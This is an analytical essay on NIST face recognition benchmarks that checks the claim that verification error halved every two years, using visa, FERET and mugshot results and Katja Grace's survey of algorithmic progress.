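The table gives the false reject rate (FRR) at each milestone as a fraction. The last column shows what the FRR would have been if it had started at 0.79 and halved every two years.

| Year | Program | Images | FRR | FRR with two-year halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Eigenface method | FERET | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 1997 | University of Southern California | FERET | 0.54 | 0.20 |
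| 2002 | Cognitec, Identix, Eyematic | Visa | 0.20 | 0.035 |
| 2006 | Neven Vision | Notre Dame portraits | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| 2006 | Toshiba | Visa | 0.026 | 0.009 |
| 2010 | NEC | Visa | 0.003 | 0.002 |

The 1993 figure comes from a later experiment, which Grother and colleagues call a retrospective implementation. Jackson (2007), in *Industry faces up to NIST challenge for better biometrics*, presents it as the score of an algorithm tested in 1993. Two researchers ran their own version of the eigenface method under the FERET test rules of September 1996, using pictures taken on different days, and someone had to give the program the position of the eyes. The 1997 program's error was a third lower, even though it had to find the eyes itself.

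Grother and colleagues describe the whole improvement as roughly three orders of magnitude, a factor of 1,000, but their own figures give a factor of about 260. Phillips (2011) gives a closer description in *Improving Face Recognition Technology*, "over two-orders-of-magnitude".

### The arithmetic of the halving claim

*Biometric Face Recognition* (2013), a review for statisticians by Phillips, Givens and colleagues, states in its abstract that errors on high-quality frontal images "have been cut in half every two years" as algorithms have become more sophisticated. Phillips's 2011 article may be an earlier source, but its abstract does not contain the claim. Neither abstract shows a calculation. The claim is probably based on NIST's series, in which error halved almost exactly every two years on average between the first and last results.

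The formula is

halving time = years ÷ log₂(old error ÷ new error)

The false reject rate fell from 0.20 in 2002 to 0.01 in 2006, a factor of 20. That is 4.3 halvings in four years, or one every 0.9 years.

| Period | Images | Change in FRR | Halving time in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 to 1997 | FERET | 0.79 to 0.54 | 7.3 |
| 1997 to 2002 | FERET, then visa | 0.54 to 0.20 | 3.5 |
| 2002 to 2006 | Visa, then Notre Dame | 0.20 to 0.01 | 0.9 |
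| 1993 to 2006 | FERET, then Notre Dame | 0.79 to 0.01 | 2.1 |
| 2002 to 2006 | Visa | 0.20 to 0.026 | 1.4 |
| 2006 to 2010 | Visa | 0.026 to 0.003 | 1.3 |

Error halved about every two years on average over the whole period, but the rate between successive milestones was never close to that. At a steady two-year halving, error would have reached 0.20 in 1997, five years before it did. By 2002 it would have been 0.035, less than a fifth of the actual figure. The Notre Dame result of 2006 returned the series to the predicted line. NIST's finding that indoor error roughly halved between the tests of 2000 and 2002 fits the claim better, but it is not part of this series.

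The series also combines results from three kinds of photograph. Grother and colleagues defend comparing results on FERET and the visa images on the grounds that both sets are low-resolution and a baseline algorithm, the eigenface method, has about the same error rate on both. It rejected 79% of legitimate users on FERET and 80% on the visa images, so much of the fall in error between 1997 and 2002 probably does reflect better algorithms. But switching to the Notre Dame portraits halved the eigenface method's error with no change in the program, which would count as two years of progress at the claimed pace.

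The visa images avoid this problem because they stayed the same in all three tests. The halving times of 1.4 and 1.3 years are similar, and both are shorter than the claimed two years. Rounding makes the second figure a little uncertain. In CampusIDNews' *Facial recognition finally living up to the hype?* (2011), Phillips gave the latest error as 0.26%, which is probably NEC's result before rounding. That figure would shorten the second halving time to 1.2 years.

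In the same interview Phillips summarized the decade's error rates as 20%, then about 1%, then 0.26%. The first and last figures come from visa photographs, but the middle one comes from studio portraits. Mixing the two makes progress appear to slow sharply after 2006, from a halving every 0.9 years to one about every two years, although the visa results show no slowdown.

Even the visa series covers only one kind of picture. The 2010 test also used police mugshots, which vary more in pose, lighting and expression. NEC's program rejected about 4% of legitimate matches on the mugshots at the same FAR, about 13 times its error rate on the visa photographs.

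### Grace's survey of algorithmic progress

Katja Grace, then a visiting fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), redrew NIST's series in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013). MIRI studies the risks of advanced AI, and Grace wanted to know how quickly machine intelligence might improve once it depended on better algorithms, and whether the improvement would be smooth or come in jumps. Large jumps would make it easier for one group to get far ahead of its competitors.

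Her survey covers chess and Go, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, operations research, machine learning, and logic puzzles called satisfiability problems. She concludes that progress mostly comes in small steps and follows "a relatively smooth curve" from year to year.

The face results contributed little to that conclusion. Grace gives them two short paragraphs and a graph that shows the three image sets separately. She calculates no rate of progress for them and does not call their curve smooth. The areas she says made fairly consistent progress over a few years are chess, Go and factoring. For machine learning, the group that includes faces, she reports steeply diminishing gains in percentage accuracy, though progress on some vision tasks had recently sped up. Citing the face results as her evidence for smoothness therefore overstates her claim.

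Whether progress in face recognition was slowing depends on how it is measured. Grace warns that progress which slows by one measure always accelerates by some other. On the visa images, the FRR fell by 17.4 percentage points between 2002 and 2006 and by only 2.3 points between 2006 and 2010, but the halving time hardly changed. The earlier improvement would have spared a border agency 174 manual checks per 1,000 travellers, and the later one 23. An engineer trying to eliminate the remaining failures would consider the two improvements about equal, because each removed a similar share of the errors.

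Grace also thinks the effort that went into the improvement most likely increased, and reports that annual US Defense Department funding for biometrics rose from $376.8 million in fiscal year 2007 to $769.7 million in 2011. If each halving takes more money than the last, a steady trend could end when budgets stop growing. The visa results fit that possibility, since the halving time stayed about the same while this budget doubled. But this is thin evidence, because biometrics includes fingerprints and irises as well as faces, and a US defence budget may not reflect what NEC spent.

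Grace's remarks on selection matter more. Problems with fast progress attract attention, so a survey of well-known benchmarks will tend to overstate progress. Developers may also sacrifice qualities that are harder to measure to improve whatever a test measures. Grace therefore trusts competitions, and assessments planned before anyone knew the results, more than retrospective comparisons.

By that standard the visa series is good evidence, because NIST assembled the images for the 2002 test, before it could know how well the programs of 2006 and 2010 would do on them. The eigenface figure for 1993 is weaker because researchers produced it afterwards. People can still be selective about which results they cite, and a fall from 20% to 1% is more quotable than one from 20% to 2.6%.

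### What the visa results can show about smoothness

The visa series has three points, four years apart. They fit a steady decline, but they would fit equally well if error had stayed at 20% until 2005 and then fallen sharply. The two intervals give similar halving times, but that is only one match and could be a coincidence. It is some evidence against large swings in the rate of decline from one four-year period to the next, and almost none about what happened within each period.

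Different companies also held the record each time, with Cognitec and Identix leading in 2002, Toshiba in 2006 and NEC in 2010. The record error rate falls whenever any developer beats it, including a newcomer, so it can fall steadily while individual developers improve unevenly or not at all. Cognitec's error on the visa images fell from 18% to about 5% between 2002 and 2006, a halving time of about 2.2 years, compared with 1.4 years for the record.

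The best result on the 2010 mugshots depended heavily on one entrant, NEC, which rejected about 4% of legitimate matches. The next best companies, Sagem and Cognitec, rejected about 10%, so without NEC the lowest error rate would have been more than twice as high. Toshiba, the leader on visa images four years earlier, rejected about 14%. These differences matter a good deal to someone who wants to infer that research advances in small steps, though not to a buyer who only wants to know what the best available product can do.

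MIRI's announcement of Grace's report defines algorithmic progress as "better performance per fixed amount of computing hardware", but NIST did not hold hardware fixed from one test to the next. The servers used in 2006 had one processor each, while the 2010 search times come from machines with 16 processor cores. Live Science's *Feds: Accuracy of Face Recognition Software Skyrockets* reported that some of the 2006 algorithms took hundreds of hours to process the visa photographs. Faster computers may also have let developers train on more pictures, and NIST did not measure the computing used for training.

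Grother and colleagues found that the most accurate algorithms of 2010 were among the fastest, whereas tests of fingerprint and iris recognition had shown a trade-off between accuracy and speed. This is some evidence that the later programs did not become more accurate simply by using more computing time, and it makes hardware a less likely explanation for NEC's lead over its competitors in 2010. It does not show how well NEC could have done with the computers of 2002.

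Grace suggests running historical algorithms on modern machines to separate the effect of better hardware from that of better algorithms. This works well for chess programs, which play better when they can search more moves, but an old face matcher would mostly make the same errors faster. For faces, the more useful experiment would limit new developers to the computing power their predecessors had for both training and matching.

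### Deep learning enters the tests

The best-known results from NIST's next tests are for identification, so they cannot extend the verification series. Changes in identification error can still show whether progress was steady.

Progress was slow at first. NIST compared four research groups that took part in its tests in both 2010 and 2013, each time with a database of 1.6 million faces. Their performance improved by 10% to almost 30%. One group cut its error from 8.9% to 6.4%, which implies a halving time of more than six years.

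NIST reported that in its 2018 test of 127 algorithms from 39 developers, 0.2% of searches failed to return the right person, compared with 4% in its previous test and 5% in 2010. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition 20 times more accurate with advances in convolutional neural networks* dates the 4% result to five years earlier. Those figures imply a halving time of about nine years between 2010 and 2013 and 1.2 years between 2013 and 2018. NIST's report, quoted in ASIS International's *Good with Faces* (2019), calls the later gains "massive" and far greater than the earlier ones.

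From 2010 to 2018, error halved every 1.7 years on average. This is close to the old claim, but the pace changed by a factor of about eight during that period. The industry was still using a similar rule of thumb in 2018. In Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018), Patrick Grother of NIST and Brian Martin of the vendor IDEMIA both said that face recognition was improving as fast as Moore's law or faster. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

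NIST credits the improvement to convolutional neural networks, a form of deep learning in which a program learns small filters and applies them across the whole image. All of the top algorithms in 2018 used these networks. Biometric Update reports that 28 developers had overtaken the best algorithm of late 2013. These figures show that the pace of the whole field changed sharply when it adopted the new method, but they are also several years apart, so they do not show whether each company improved suddenly or gradually.

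In her survey, Grace quotes the computer scientist Yann LeCun on the 2012 ImageNet contest in object recognition, where a convolutional network had an error of 15% and its competitors 25%. LeCun attributed the win to a relatively well-established method, a large dataset and a very efficient implementation on graphics processors. If the same combination produced the progress on faces, then much of that progress depended on more computing power and more data, and was not algorithmic progress in MIRI's sense.

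It is also unclear whether deep learning made progress faster than it had been before 2010. Identification error halved every 1.2 years after 2013, which is close to the 1.3 or 1.4 years for verification on the visa images. The slow years from 2010 to 2013 may have been the exception. The two tasks and their photographs are too different for this comparison to settle the matter.

### Very low error rates and mistakes in the labels

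*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) treats face recognition as a guide to how fast commercially important AI is advancing. It reports that verification error on mugshots and visa photographs fell from close to 50% to a fraction of a percent in the four years to 2020. The starting figure is far above the 0.3% that NEC achieved on visa photographs in 2010, so it must reflect different test conditions and does not belong in the same series.

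In *The Pros and Cons of Face Recognition*, a vendor's talk at a NIST conference, Klare (2022) said that verification error had fallen about fiftyfold in five years, which is equivalent to halving every 0.9 years. This figure is for a FAR of one in a million, a thousand times stricter than in the tests of 2002 to 2010.

Identification error, by contrast, may have begun to level off. Kim and colleagues give a figure of 0.13% for recent systems, not much below the 0.2% of 2018. If the two searches were comparable, the halving time over those seven years would be about 11 years. Grother attributed most of the remaining errors to long-term ageing and to injuries that change how a face looks, according to AFCEA, a US association for defence and security technology.

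Others may be mistakes in the records. For example, in 2010 Grother and colleagues found an unexpectedly high FRR for mugshots taken less than six months apart. The cause turned out to be profile photographs mislabelled as frontal.

Such mistakes hardly matter when a program rejects 20% of legitimate users, but they can make up most of the measured error when it rejects 0.1%. If one in every 1,000 supposedly same-person pairs actually shows two different people, a perfect program would reject those pairs and appear to have an FRR of 0.1%. In the same test, a developer that halved its true error from 0.2% to 0.1% would see its measured rate fall only from about 0.3% to 0.2%. The measured halving time would lengthen even though real progress had not slowed.

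The opposite mistake, one person enrolled under two names, makes a correct match look like a false accept. At a FAR of one in a million, one such pair in a million comparisons would account for every false accept allowed. The testers would then have to raise the threshold, and the program would reject more legitimate users because of an error in the database.
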